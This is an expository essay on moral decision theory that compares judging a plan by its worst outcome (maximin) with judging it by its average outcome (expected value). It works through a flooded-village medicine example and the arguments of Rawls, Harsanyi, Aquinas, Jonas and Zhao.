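# Judging Action Sequences by Their Worst Outcome or by Their Average Outcome

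## The two rules and what they evaluate

In ethics and decision theory, an action sequence is a series of actions, such as a plan, that someone evaluates as a whole. A sequence can often lead to several outcomes that may differ in ethical value, so an evaluator needs a rule for turning those values into one. Puristic evaluation gives the sequence the value of its ethically worst outcome. Liberal evaluation gives it the average value of its outcomes. The two rules favour the same plan in many cases and different plans in others. Puristic evaluation requires only a ranking of the outcomes, while liberal evaluation also requires a measure of how much the outcomes differ in ethical value.

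### A truck or a boat

A flood has cut off a village where many people are ill, and a health officer has one consignment of medicine to send. Under plan A, her team loads all of it on a truck, drives over a weak bridge and treats the whole village. If the bridge gives way, the driver swims to safety but the medicine is lost. Under plan B, the team packs as much as will fit into a small boat, rows upriver and treats the most serious cases. The boat arrives by evening if the current is gentle, or the next morning if it is strong, by which time some patients have got worse. The officer thinks the bridge is as likely to hold as to fail, and the current is as likely to be gentle as strong.

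She then gives each outcome a number for how good it is ethically, all things considered. The numbers are not head counts, and zero only marks the worst of the four outcomes.

| | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Worst value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (truck) | medicine lost: 0 | whole village treated: 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Plan B (boat) | boat arrives next morning: 2 | boat arrives by evening: 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

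The officer should send the boat if she judges by the worst outcome, and the truck if she judges by the average. Two people could agree about the bridge, the river and the value of every outcome and still disagree about which to send.

The two rules agree on many risky choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* assigns numbers to a case that Frank Jackson published in 1991. A doctor can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, which will partly relieve it, or with drug B or C. One of B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which. If death is valued at −100, a complete cure at 100 and partial relief at 90, drugs B and C each have an average of 0 and a worst value of −100. Drug A's average and worst value are both 90. Averaging is enough to explain the doctor's caution, so the case gives no special support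 to puristic evaluation. The rules disagree in cases like the flooded village, where the riskier plan has the better average.

### Sequences, outcomes and values

The computer science paper *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker) defines an action sequence of length k as an assignment of one action to each time point from 0 to k − 1. A history records the state of the world at every time point and what each agent did in between. If the starting state and every agent's actions are fixed, only one history is possible. Otherwise, there can be several. In the paper's running example, a childcare robot hands out toys to two children, Adam and Beth, without knowing what they will do. The robot's action fails if a child reaches for the same toy, so the same robot plan is compatible with many histories. The health officer's plan also has several possible histories, because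 the bridge and the current are uncertain.

On most accounts, an outcome includes more than the final result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows an outcome to include the act itself and even the identity and motives of the person who does it. McCarthy, in *Probability in Ethics*, works with complete world-histories, past, present and future. Neither rule therefore commits its user to the view that results alone matter. Someone who thinks that a broken promise counts against a plan, however well the plan ends, can include the broken promise in the outcome and lower the outcome's value accordingly.

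The ethical value of an outcome o is a number, v(o), for how good or bad o is ethically. For a sequence S with possible outcomes o₁, …, oₙ, the rules are these:

- Puristic evaluation: value of S = min { v(o₁), …, v(oₙ) }
- Liberal evaluation with equal weights: value of S = ( v(o₁) + … + v(oₙ) ) / n
- Liberal evaluation with probability weights: value of S = p₁v(o₁) + … + pₙv(oₙ), where pᵢ is the probability of oᵢ and the probabilities add up to 1

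In the officer's case the two averages are equal because all her chances are even, but they differ when the chances are uneven. If the bridge has only a one-third probability of holding, the equal-weight average of plan A is still 3, but its probability-weighted average is 2, so plan B ranks higher with 2.5. The plans tie on the probability-weighted average when the bridge's probability of holding is 5/12. The puristic value of plan A is 0 in all these cases, and would be 0 even if the bridge had only one chance in a million of failing.

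Another weakness of equal weights is that the average depends on how the outcomes are listed. Someone could list "the bridge fails at the near end" and "the bridge fails at the far end" as two outcomes, each worth 0. The equal-weight average of plan A then falls to 2, although the bridge is the same. Probability weights avoid this because the two failures share the probability that the single one had. In *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey of how to compare sets of possible results, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) raise a similar worry about counting the circumstances that lead to the same outcome, since the count may depend on an arbitrary way of dividing them. Equal weights are therefore most suitable when there is a natural list of outcomes and no one can provide probabilities.

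Liberal evaluation is also narrower than expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. Liberal evaluation averages the ethical values themselves, whereas expected utility theory averages utilities, which may be any increasing function of how good an outcome is. An officer who took the square root of each ethical value before averaging would get about 1.22 for plan A and 1.57 for plan B, so she would send the boat. She would be maximising expected utility but not following liberal evaluation.

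"Puristic" and "liberal" are labels for two older rules, and it is unclear who first used the words in this sense. Most of the literature calls the puristic rule maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, and calls the liberal rule expected value. "Puristic" suits a rule under which one bad possibility determines the value of the whole plan. "Liberal" has no political meaning here. Grandi and colleagues call the worst-case comparison of plans "pessimistic". *A Logical Study of Moral Responsibility* uses a simple version that ranks action a above action b if the worst outcome compatible with a is better than the worst outcome compatible with b.

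### What "several outcomes" can mean

Saying that a plan has several outcomes can mean that any one of them could happen, that the plan has several effects, or that the world passes through several states while the plan runs. "Worst" and "average" apply to something different in each case.

Plans A and B each have several possible outcomes, exactly one of which will occur. A plan's worst value measures how badly things could go, and its average measures how well they go on balance, given the chances of each outcome. Barberà and colleagues illustrate this with two objects, x and y, where x is better. Someone who maximises expected utility ranks getting x for certain first, a gamble between x and y second, and getting y for certain last. Someone who follows maximin also ranks x first, but ranks the gamble level with y.

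Joint effects behave differently, because all of them occur. Barberà and colleagues use the example of candidates for a committee of no fixed size. If two candidates are both good, having both may well be better than having only the better one, and if both are bad, having both may be worse than having only the worse one. Neither rule allows these rankings, since the minimum and the average of two values never lie above the higher or below the lower one. Suppose the truck certainly gets through and brings medicine, worth 6, along with the village's post, worth 1. The average effect is 3.5, so carrying the post makes the plan look worse. The worst effect is 1, the value of the post. A sum would be the natural measure here, though it needs a zero that separates good effects from bad ones. The worst joint effect is still useful for measuring the gravest harm that a plan is certain to do, for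 instance to a farmer whose crop lies in the truck's path, but this is a different concern from risk.

Both rules can also be applied to the successive states of a single plan. Suppose the village's condition over three days has the values 1, 1 and 7 under one plan and 3, 3 and 3 under another, with no uncertainty about either. The average is 3 for both plans, but the worst value is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. The worst value here is the lowest point that the villagers will certainly live through. Both measures ignore order, so 7, 1 and 1 would score the same as 1, 1 and 7, although the village ends in misery in the first case and in good health in the second. The toy-sharing robot shows why no single treatment of stages suits every ethical concern. Grandi and colleagues give it three values to respect. Each child should have at least one toy at the end, and the children should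 end with equally many, but the rule that nobody may take a toy from someone else has to hold at every moment.

Outcomes are usually read as alternatives, and that is the reading to assume unless the context gives another. This reading is practical because if an outcome is a whole history, as it is for McCarthy, it includes the post, the flattened crop and the bad second day, and v(o) already reflects them. How to weigh effects and stages against each other is still a hard question, but it is part of determining v(o). The puristic and liberal rules are then needed only to handle uncertainty about which history will occur.

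Something other than the planner must determine which outcome occurs. If the officer could decide at the riverbank whether the bridge would hold, she would decide that it should, and the value of plan A would be 6. Barberà and colleagues therefore distinguish between sets where chance selects the outcome and sets where the agent does. When the agent selects and cares only about the final result, the best element determines the value of the set.

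Some philosophers would object that, if exactly one outcome will occur, a plan should simply get the value of that outcome. On this view, plan A is worth 6 if the bridge would in fact hold, whatever the officer knows, and neither rule is needed. McCarthy discusses two arguments for this view and rejects both. In the first, an engineer who knows that the bridge will hold tells the officer, "You ought to send the truck", and seems to be right. McCarthy replies, in discussing Jackson's drugs example, that such a remark is itself new evidence. Once the officer has heard it, she can rule out collapse, and plan A is better on either rule. The second argument is that probabilities vary between people and over time, so only an all-knowing observer's seem special enough to determine what one ought to do. McCarthy answers that the difficulty of choosing among probabilities does not show that there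 is no right choice. He adds that the rival view gives people in the officer's position very little guidance. This seems the stronger point, since she has to send something before she knows whether the bridge will hold.

### Evaluating, choosing and permitting

Evaluating a sequence means giving it a value, or at least a place in a ranking. *Relative uncertainty aversion and additively representable set rankings* treats evaluation and choice as two steps. The agent first ranks the sets of possible outcomes, then selects an available action whose set ranks highest. With finitely many outcomes and a complete ranking, there is always such an action. Puristic evaluation is a rule for the first step, and adding the second step gives maximin. A person can evaluate plans without choosing any of them, as in an inquiry into what the health officer might have done.

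Whether a plan is permissible also depends on the rule used to turn values into verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents expected utility theory as permitting exactly the options with the highest expected utility. Combined with liberal evaluation, that standard would forbid plan B, which seems harsh because plan B is sure to get medicine to the sickest people. If a relief agency instead permits any plan with a value of at least 1, it would allow the boat but not the truck under puristic evaluation, and both under liberal evaluation.

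Other tests of permissibility do not start from a value for the whole plan. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel extend principles that philosophers had stated for single actions to plans. These include versions of "do no harm" and the principle of double effect, which roughly allows some harms as side effects but not as means. A plan could have the best worst outcome and the best average outcome and still fail such a test.

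A rule can also be a standard of rightness without being a method for making decisions. The officer might believe that the probability-weighted average determines which plan is right, but still choose a plan by its worst outcome when she has no idea what the probabilities are.

### Ordinal and interval scales

Averaging the officer's numbers is meaningful only if they show more than an order, and numbers on an ordinal scale show only an order. For example, someone who ranks three days from coldest to warmest may number them 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 50, and the two lists carry the same information.

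A thermometer gives an interval scale, on which differences can also be compared. Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit, and the second step is twice as large as the first on both scales. But 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as warm" as 10, because 68 is not twice 50. The zero and the size of a degree are conventions. Replacing every value v on an interval scale with av + b, where a is positive, loses no information, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains for utilities.

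If the officer's values are only ordinal, she can replace the 6 with a 4, because rescuing the whole village still ranks highest. Plan A's average then drops from 3 to 2, below plan B's 2.5, while the worst values remain 0 for plan A and 2 for plan B.

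## Judging by the worst outcome

An officer who can only rank outcomes can still use puristic evaluation, but she also needs a reason to judge a plan by its worst outcome.

### A single defect

An old maxim of Christian moral theology, that any one defect makes an act bad, seems to support judging by the worst outcome. The idea comes from a writer of about AD 500 whom scholars call Pseudo-Dionysius, because he borrowed the name of Dionysius the Areopagite, a man whom St Paul converted in Athens. In *The Works Of Dionysius The Areopagite Volumes 1 & 2*, he traces good things to one cause and evils to many causes, which he describes as weaknesses and ill-proportioned mixtures.

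Thomas Aquinas quoted the maxim in the thirteenth century, in *The Goodness and Badness of Human Acts in General*, a part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He says an act can be good in four respects: simply as an action, in its object (roughly, what the person does, such as using her own property or taking someone else's), in its circumstances, and in its purpose. An act is good without qualification only if it is good in all four. Giving alms out of vanity fails because of its purpose, and stealing to give to the poor fails because of its object.

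The maxim works like a minimum. If a sound component scores 1 and a defective one scores 0, the act is good exactly when its lowest score is 1. But the components of an act are all present together, as the almsgiver's vanity is present while he gives. When the truck sets off, the loss of the medicine is only a possible outcome, and it won't happen if the bridge holds.

Getting from the maxim to puristic evaluation therefore requires three further claims. The first is that a merely possible bad outcome is already a defect in the plan. This is somewhat plausible, since a reckless driver acts badly even if nobody gets hurt. The second is that the defect is equally serious however improbable the outcome. This is much harder to accept, because whether driving is reckless depends largely on how likely it is to hurt someone. The third is that the plan is exactly as bad as its worst possible outcome.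 But the maxim gives only the verdict "bad", without degrees, so it does not imply that stealing for the poor, which has one defect, is as bad as stealing out of vanity, which has two.

Aquinas discusses results separately, in *Of Goodness And Malice In External Human Actions*. If a man foresees that many evils may follow from his act but acts anyway, the act is worse because his will is more disordered. Unforeseen results also count if they follow from the nature of the act and in most cases, but not if they follow by accident and rarely. Aquinas therefore counts possible evils against an act, but he treats them as adding to its badness and, for unforeseen results, considers how often they occur, neither of which is part of puristic evaluation.

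### Choosing without probabilities

A more modern argument starts from not knowing how likely each possible state of the world is. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald studied how to choose a method for drawing conclusions from data under this condition. He proposed working out each method's expected loss in each state and choosing the method whose greatest expected loss is smallest. The rule is called "maximin" because minimising the greatest loss is the same as maximising the smallest gain. The economist John Harsanyi (1975) recalls in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* that maximin and its variants were the prevailing view of choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s.

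Wald's rule is less pessimistic than puristic evaluation, because it takes the worst case only over unknown states and still averages over known chances within each state. Suppose the officer doesn't know whether the bridge is sound or rotten, but knows that a sound bridge always holds and a rotten one holds a third of the time. Plan A has an expected value of 6 if the bridge is sound and 2 if it is rotten, so its value under Wald's rule is 2. Its puristic value is still 0. The two rules give the same value only if there are no chances to average within a state.

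Now suppose the officer knows nothing about the bridge. She cannot calculate a probability-weighted average, and an equal-weight average depends on how she lists the outcomes. The worst value needs no weights, but that alone does not show she should use it, because the *best* value needs no weights either. An optimist could use the same reasoning to send the truck in the hope of getting the 6. The argument for using the worst value needs a further premise in favour of caution, and John Milnor's axioms for choice under ignorance later made premises of this kind explicit.

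*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two possible sources of the caution. One is aversion to ambiguity. On this view, people who cannot assign precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. If the officer knows only that the bridge's probability of holding lies between 1/4 and 3/4, plan A's average lies between 1.5 and 4.5, and she should use 1.5. If she knows nothing about the probability, it may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest average is 0, the puristic value. Puristic evaluation therefore suits a pessimist in complete ignorance, and anyone who has learned even a little about the bridge has a reason to depart from it.

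The other source is risk aversion, which means giving worse scenarios more weight whether or not their probabilities are known. This could justify counting the loss of the medicine twice or ten times over, but it takes a further argument to show that nothing else should count.

Complete pessimism makes sense against an opponent. If a saboteur knows the plan and can choose whether the bridge falls, the planner should expect the worst outcome. The political philosopher John Rawls used this comparison when he observed that his principles of justice are those a person would choose if an enemy were going to assign him his place in society. He added that nobody should reason from the false premise that such an enemy exists. The river in the delivery example is not an opponent, so this reason for complete pessimism does not apply there.

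### Rawls's conditions

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position, talents or interests in it. He compared his answer to maximin, because it judges institutions by how the worst-off fare under them. But he also wrote, in 1971, that maximin is not a suitable guide to uncertain choices in general. Borrowing from the economist William Fellner, he named three features that make it attractive in special cases:

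- The person choosing has no reliable basis for estimating probabilities.
- She cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

To illustrate the rule, Rawls gave a table of gains and losses in hundreds of dollars. The last column here adds the equal-weight average.

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst | Average |
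|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 | 4.3 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 | 4.3 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 6.3 |

Decision 3 is best under both maximin and averaging. The table shows how to apply maximin but gives no reason to prefer it to averaging.

The flooded village does not meet Rawls's conditions. The officer has probabilities, and she cares a lot about doing better than the boat's guaranteed 2, since the step from 2 to 6 is twice the step from 0 to 2. Suppose instead that the boat can carry enough for everyone whose life is in danger, and the truck would add only some relief for mild cases. The boat's outcomes might then be worth 9 and 9.5, and the truck's 0 and 10. Rawls's second and third conditions are now met, and sending the boat seems clearly sensible. But if the current is equally likely to be gentle or strong, the boat's average is 9.25, so someone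 judging by the average would also send the boat unless the bridge's probability of holding was above 0.925.

This also explains why Rawls could give the absence of probabilities a minor role in his later work. If the guaranteed level is quite satisfactory and the alternatives may be intolerable, rough doubts about the odds are enough to justify maximin. His conditions therefore make a good case for *using* maximin in some situations, but they are a weak basis for puristic evaluation as a general account of what a plan is worth.

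Rawls's conditions also require more information than the rule itself. If we say that the officer cares little about the step from 9 to 10 but gravely about the drop to 0, we are comparing differences, which takes more than a ranking. She might manage with labels such as "satisfactory" and "intolerable", but those also contain more information than a ranking. Someone who adopts puristic evaluation because she has only an ordinal scale cannot check whether Rawls's conditions hold using that scale alone.

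### Precaution and the bad prognosis

Environmental policy seems to offer situations suited to maximin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists several motives for precaution, including anger at past decisions that ignored early warnings, moral concern for health, nature and future generations, and the search for a rational way to choose under uncertainty. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner pursued the last of these in 2006. His "core precautionary principle" recommends maximin when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threats considered are realistic.

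For a threat such as runaway warming, this means showing that nobody can put reliable odds on the worst outcomes, that those outcomes are unacceptable, and that people would lose little they care about by cutting emissions. The last claim is the most open to dispute, because growth that a rich country could give up with little loss may be what a poor country needs to escape hunger. Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher who works on climate uncertainty, defends a similarly limited precautionary principle as a decision rule for situations where cost–benefit analysis does not give an answer.

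*There is no core to precaution* raises a different objection to Gardiner. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions about precaution better than his principle does. The practices can't be ranked from weak to strong, and the paper concludes that looking for one rule behind them makes little sense. If so, a person can be thoroughly cautious without ever choosing the plan with the best worst outcome. For example, the officer could send a scout to test the bridge, or split the load.

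Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, gave caution a more directly ethical basis in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that a prediction of disaster should carry more weight than a prediction of success, because nobody can reliably forecast the effects of modern technology, which are so large and lasting that people may have no chance to correct a mistake. In his view, people may risk much of what is their own, and cannot avoid risking some of what belongs to others in ordinary life, but nobody has the right to risk the existence of humankind. Missing out on the greatest possible good would not end humanity, as the greatest possible evil would, so people should act on the prediction of disaster wherever that evil is a real prospect.

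Jonas's argument is powerful when a technology might end human life, but it does not extend to a decision about a truckload of medicine. His reasons depend on irreversibility and on the rights of people who have no say, and most worst outcomes involve neither to nearly the same degree. His rule is also hard to apply when both courses are dangerous. If a new energy source might destroy civilisation and so might going without it, both choices have a bad prognosis.

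### The job in Chicago

Harsanyi's review of Rawls contains the best-known objection to maximin. In his example, you live in New York and have two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and starts tomorrow, so you would have to fly, with a very small chance that the plane crashes. Leaving other dangers aside, the worst outcome of taking the New York job is being alive with a bad job, while the worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death. Maximin therefore requires you to stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much you want the better job.

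Harsanyi calls this highly irrational and traces it to a failure of continuity. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose death is worth 0, the poor job in New York 9,999 and the excellent job in Chicago 10,000, and let p be the probability of a crash. The average value of going to Chicago is 10,000(1 − p), which is higher than the value of the New York job whenever p is below one in 10,000. As flying gets safer, this average rises smoothly towards 10,000. The puristic value stays at 0 for any positive p, however small, and jumps to 10,000 when p reaches zero.

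Harsanyi also described a doctor with a single dose of antibiotic and two patients who need it, one otherwise healthy and the other dying of cancer. He argued that Rawls's principle would give the dose to the dying patient, who is worse off, although the healthy one would gain far more. Rawls replied that maximin applied to the large institutions of a society and not to small-scale decisions like a doctor's. In a postscript, Harsanyi objected that the same problem arises when a country allocates medical care among hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked what number of people could mark the boundary. This is a fair objection to anyone who would reserve puristic evaluation for "big" decisions without explaining why size matters. But the doctor's problem concerns distribution between people and involves no uncertainty.

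Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed less about uncertainty than their exchange suggests. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) calls maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices "two very different things", and gives reasons for the first that do not depend on the second. He later wrote that Harsanyi was right that maximin would be irrational as a general rule for risk and uncertainty, but that he had never proposed it as one. The flight example also fails to meet Rawls's conditions for using maximin, since airlines have accident statistics and the traveller cares very much about improving on the tedious job.

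That reply defends Rawls by giving up maximin as a general rule, so it doesn't help someone who values every plan by its worst outcome. Harsanyi also claimed that maximin gives sensible advice only where it recommends much the same as expected utility. The revised village example, with its values of 9, 9.5, 0 and 10, partly supports him. The remaining dispute is whether an officer with no evidence about the bridge still has a probability for it. Harsanyi thought that a rational person always does, while Rawls thought that a probability should rest on some known facts before anyone bases an important decision on it. If Rawls is right, some choices lack the probabilities that expected utility needs, and maximin remains a candidate for those choices.

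### What a minimum leaves out

Puristic evaluation ignores more than improbability. Suppose the officer can give the truck driver a leaflet that explains the doses. With the leaflet, the village does as well as it can and the outcome is worth 6. Without it, some patients take the wrong amount and the outcome is worth 5. If the bridge gives way, the medicine is lost and the outcome is worth 0 with or without the leaflet. The plans with and without the leaflet therefore have the outcomes {0, 6} and {0, 5}, respectively.

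The plan with the leaflet dominates the other because it is equally good if things go badly and better if they go well. Yet both plans have the puristic value 0, so an officer who looked only at that value would have no reason to hand over the leaflet. A sensible evaluation should rank the dominating plan higher. Puristic evaluation can rank the two equally, though it never ranks the dominated plan higher, since the dominating plan's worst outcome is at least as good.

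A defender of maximin can break such ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, a rule known as leximin. This resolves the leaflet case, but the defender must admit that the worst outcome is not all that matters. Leximin does not help with a pair of options that Rawls himself considered. The first yields 0 or n, and the second yields 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, the first yields 0 or 1,000, and the second yields 0.001 or 1. Maximin picks the second option because its worst outcome is better by 0.001, and since there is no tie, leximin does the same. Rawls accepted that this would be irrational for a large enough n. He replied that such extreme choices do not arise when people design the basic institutions of a society, but they could arise when someone compares ordinary plans.

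If a plan can already end in the worst outcome, adding more ways to reach that outcome doesn't lower the plan's puristic value either. Suppose a second road to the village crosses three weak bridges instead of one. Each bridge is as likely to hold as to fail, independently of the others, and the medicine is lost if any of them fails. The truck gets through with probability 1/2 on the first road and 1/8 on the second, so the averages are 3 and 0.75, but the puristic value is 0 for both.

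### When anything might go wrong

Harsanyi added that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or marry, because a car might hit him, the bridge might collapse or the marriage might end in disaster. The argument assumes that the alternative is safer. In the story of the two jobs, Harsanyi treats the chance of dying soon from anything but a plane crash as zero. In real life, a person who stays at home may die in a fire, and a New Yorker may die on the way to a dull job. If death is the worst outcome of both jobs, maximin ranks them equally and does not forbid the flight.

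The charge of paralysis therefore needs restating. Almost every plan has some terrible possible outcome, and if those outcomes are equally terrible, almost all plans get the same value. The officer will then permit nearly everything if her rule is to permit the highest-ranked plans, and forbid nearly everything if her rule is to permit only plans that reach some minimum value. Neither rule helps her choose between the truck and the boat.

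If the remote outcomes are not equally terrible, the rule does rank the options, but the ranking may be worse than none. The driver in the original story swims to safety if the bridge fails, but there must be some tiny chance that he drowns. There is also some tiny chance that the boat capsizes and both rowers drown. Suppose the first outcome is worth −10 and the second −20. These are now the puristic values of the truck and the boat, so under the rule the officer should send the truck. Before she thought of these accidents, the boat had the higher value under the same rule, 2 to 0. Her choice now depends on the two least likely events, even though nothing about the river has changed.

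The natural reply is that she should ignore negligible possibilities. Hopster reports that scholars of precaution, despite their other disagreements, seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility. This solves the problem of the drownings, and probably of the street and the flight. It doesn't help with the leaflet, the three bridges, or marriage, which ends badly too often for anyone to call the possibility far-fetched.

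Ignoring negligible possibilities also has drawbacks. To call a possibility negligible, the officer has to know something about its probability, and the lack of such knowledge was a main reason for looking at the worst outcome. Rough knowledge may be enough, since a person can know that something is far-fetched without knowing whether its chance is one in a million or one in a billion. But she still needs a cutoff, and Harsanyi's discontinuity returns there. Suppose she ignores anything less likely than one in a thousand. Plan A is then worth 0 if the chance of collapse is just above that cutoff and 6 if it is just below. The original jump at least came at the point where the danger disappeared altogether, while this one comes between two bridges that are almost equally safe.

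Like equal weights, a threshold makes the value depend on how the officer lists the outcomes. A one-in-a-hundred chance of collapse is above the threshold. But if she lists the failure of each of twenty girders separately, at one in 2,000 each, every item is below it and plan A becomes worth 6. Small risks also accumulate over time. A driver who crosses a bridge every day for a year, with a one-in-2,000 chance of collapse each time, has about a one-in-six chance of falling into the river. So the officer would have to group similar failures and apply the threshold to the whole plan.

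Even then, no single threshold will suit every harm. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a consignment is reasonable to ignore, but the same chance of ending humankind, the case Jonas had in mind, is alarming. The officer could lower the threshold as the harm grows, but she would then be trading probability against severity, and to do that consistently she has to know how much worse one outcome is than another.

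## Judging by the average outcome

Under liberal evaluation, halving the probability of a loss improves a plan exactly as much as halving the size of the loss.

### Expected moral value

A plan's expected moral value is the probability-weighted average of its possible ethical values. Many philosophers assume that a person facing uncertainty should choose the option with the highest expected moral value, which Frank Jackson called "the obvious answer". Zhao defends this rule in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* but complains that its supporters have given little argument for it. The rule ranks a 51 per cent chance of saving ten people above saving five for certain, because the gamble saves 5.1 people on average, and it makes no extra allowance for the 49 per cent chance of saving nobody.

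The rule also needs probabilities, and it is unclear which ones to use. Objective probabilities, such as the chance that a radium atom decays, are authoritative, but McCarthy doubts that they exist in any usable form for one-off events like a run on a particular bank next year. A person's own degrees of belief are easier to obtain, but the best-known theory of them would allow someone to be nearly sure that the world will end today. The officer's bridge is a one-off case, like the bank. "One half" may be a reasonable estimate if an engineer has inspected the bridge, but if the officer knows nothing about its condition, the figure needs some other justification.

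The traditional justification for equal weights is the principle of insufficient reason, which goes back to Jacob Bernoulli and Pierre-Simon Laplace. Under this principle, a person who has no reason to think any one of several mutually exclusive possibilities more likely than another should treat them as equally probable. The equal-weight average is the expected moral value calculated with those probabilities.

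Sinn (1980), in *A Rehabilitation of the Principle of Insufficient Reason*, derives the principle from the independence axiom and the assumption that a person can rank her options consistently. The axiom implies that replacing part of a lottery with something equally good leaves the lottery as good as before. The core of the argument is a trick by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. An urn holds black and white balls in an unknown ratio, and you win $100 if you correctly name the colour of the next ball. Most people will pay less for this game than for the same game with an urn they know to be half black. If you let a fair coin choose your colour, your chance of winning is one half whatever the ratio, since half the share of black balls plus half the share of white balls is always one half. If you have no preference between the colours, letting the coin choose should not change what the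 game is worth, so the game with the unknown urn is worth as much as the game with the half-black urn.

Someone averse to ambiguity can reject the step that says a mixture of two equally good things must be exactly as good as either. She sees the coin as a hedge because it turns unknown odds into known ones. Sinn regards this as a mistake, but whether it is one is the point in dispute. The result also supplies only the weights and doesn't determine how to use them. A follower of puristic evaluation could agree that an unknown bridge is just like a bridge with an even chance of holding, and still give the truck the value 0 in both cases.

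### Every outcome counts

The dosage leaflet raises the truck's average outcome from 2.5 to 3, so an officer who judges by the average has a reason to hand over the leaflet. Any change in an outcome's value shifts the average by that change times the outcome's probability.

Averaging therefore respects dominance. If two plans have the same number of equally likely outcomes, ranked from worst to best, and one plan is at least as good at every rank and better at one, then its total is higher and so is its average. The same holds when the officer compares the plans state by state (bridge holds, bridge fails), as long as each state has a nonzero probability.

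This is a clear advantage over the minimum, but many other rules share it. An officer who averages the square roots of her values also hands over the leaflet, because a higher value always has a higher square root, but she sends the boat. An officer who counts the worst outcome twice does both as well. Requiring that every outcome count doesn't settle how much each should count, so a defender of the plain average needs a further argument.

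### A thousand deliveries

Zhao looks to the long run for a reason to judge by the average outcome. Suppose an avalanche has trapped ten hikers, and a rescuer can either save four for certain or take a gamble with an even chance of saving all ten or nobody. Many people prefer to save the four, and that seems permissible. But nearly everyone would choose the gamble as a policy for a large number of such rescues.

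This is because independent risks partly cancel out. Suppose the officer faces her original choice repeatedly, with a new bridge and a new current each time. A truck achieves 0.5 more than a boat on average, so the trucks' expected lead after n deliveries is 0.5n. The typical spread around that figure, its standard deviation, is about 3√n, which grows more slowly than the lead. The chance that the trucks have achieved less in total than boats would have is roughly one in twenty after 100 deliveries and under one in a million after 1,000.

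Zhao concedes that a risk-averse person may not be persuaded by how small the chance of doing worse is, since giving bad results extra weight is what makes her risk-averse. Zhao therefore adapts a theorem that the economist Stephen Ross proved about risk-averse people. The theorem concerns someone who maximises the average of a utility function that rises more and more slowly, which makes her dislike risk. She faces a long series of independent choices, each between a riskier option with a higher expected value and a safer one with a lower expected value, and no single choice has far larger stakes than the others. If the series is long enough, she will prefer taking the riskier option every time to taking the safer option every time.

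The theorem excludes only people for whom losses get worse exponentially or faster. One such person in Zhao's examples would rather lose $50 for certain than run a 1 in 10³⁰ risk of losing $100. Few people are like that, but anyone who applies puristic evaluation to the whole series is even more extreme. The worst possible total over 1,000 deliveries is 0 for the trucks and 2,000 for the boats, so she still sends the boats, and lengthening the series only widens the gap. The long-run argument can persuade moderately cautious people to judge by the average. It can also show a strict follower of the worst case that her rule loses an expected 500 units over those deliveries, but she would not recognise that as a reason to abandon it.

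Preferring a policy does not by itself give someone a reason to follow it today. Zhao's solution is resolute choice, which means picking the best long-term plan and carrying it out even where a single step looks unattractive in isolation. If a cautious officer instead plans backwards from her last choice, she expects to send the boat on her final delivery. Knowing this, she prefers the boat for the delivery before it, and so on back to the first. She therefore sends boats throughout her career, although she would have preferred to send trucks throughout. Zhao makes the same case for groups. If disease-control agencies around the world each choose between an even chance of saving 1,000 patients and a certainty of saving 400, each may prefer the certainty for itself while preferring that they all take the chance. Zhao argues that an agency that exempts itself from the better rule fails to treat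 the others as equals.

### When the long run is missing

The long-run argument fails if the risks are not independent. If all the bridges share a design flaw, either all hold or all collapse. A thousand trucks will then achieve either 6,000 or nothing. This is the original gamble on a larger scale, so anyone who disliked it before has no reason to like it now. The argument also fails if the series is too short. An officer about to retire has few choices left, and Zhao grants that such an officer may have no reason to average. Oddly, this means that a young officer and an old one at the same river with the same information ought to act differently.

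Judging by the average is also a problem when someone faces a single momentous choice. Zhao imagines a game show contestant who has won $50,000 for a charity and has a 10 per cent chance of answering the $1 million question correctly. Every $5 buys a mosquito net, and the last net does as much good as the first. Trying would bring the charity $100,000 on average, twice what she has already won, but nine times in ten it would get nothing. Few people ever face a second choice of that size, so a loss will probably never average out. The problem is much worse for someone choosing between an even chance of saving a million people and a certainty of saving 400,000. If a choice might end humankind, as in the cases that worried Jonas, a loss would leave no later choices at all.

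Zhao accepts that the argument does not apply to a choice whose stakes far outweigh all the others, and claims only that almost everyone should average in almost all decisions. That is still a substantial conclusion, but it does not cover some of the choices where people most want guidance. To defend averaging in those choices, one has to argue that the average is the right standard even for a gamble taken once.

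### Nine good outcomes and a terrible one

Suppose a plan has ten equally likely outcomes, nine worth 10 and one worth −50. Its average is (90 − 50)/10 = 4, so liberal evaluation ranks it above a plan that is certain to yield 3. To many people this looks wrong, because averaging lets the good outcomes make up for the bad one even though only one outcome will occur.

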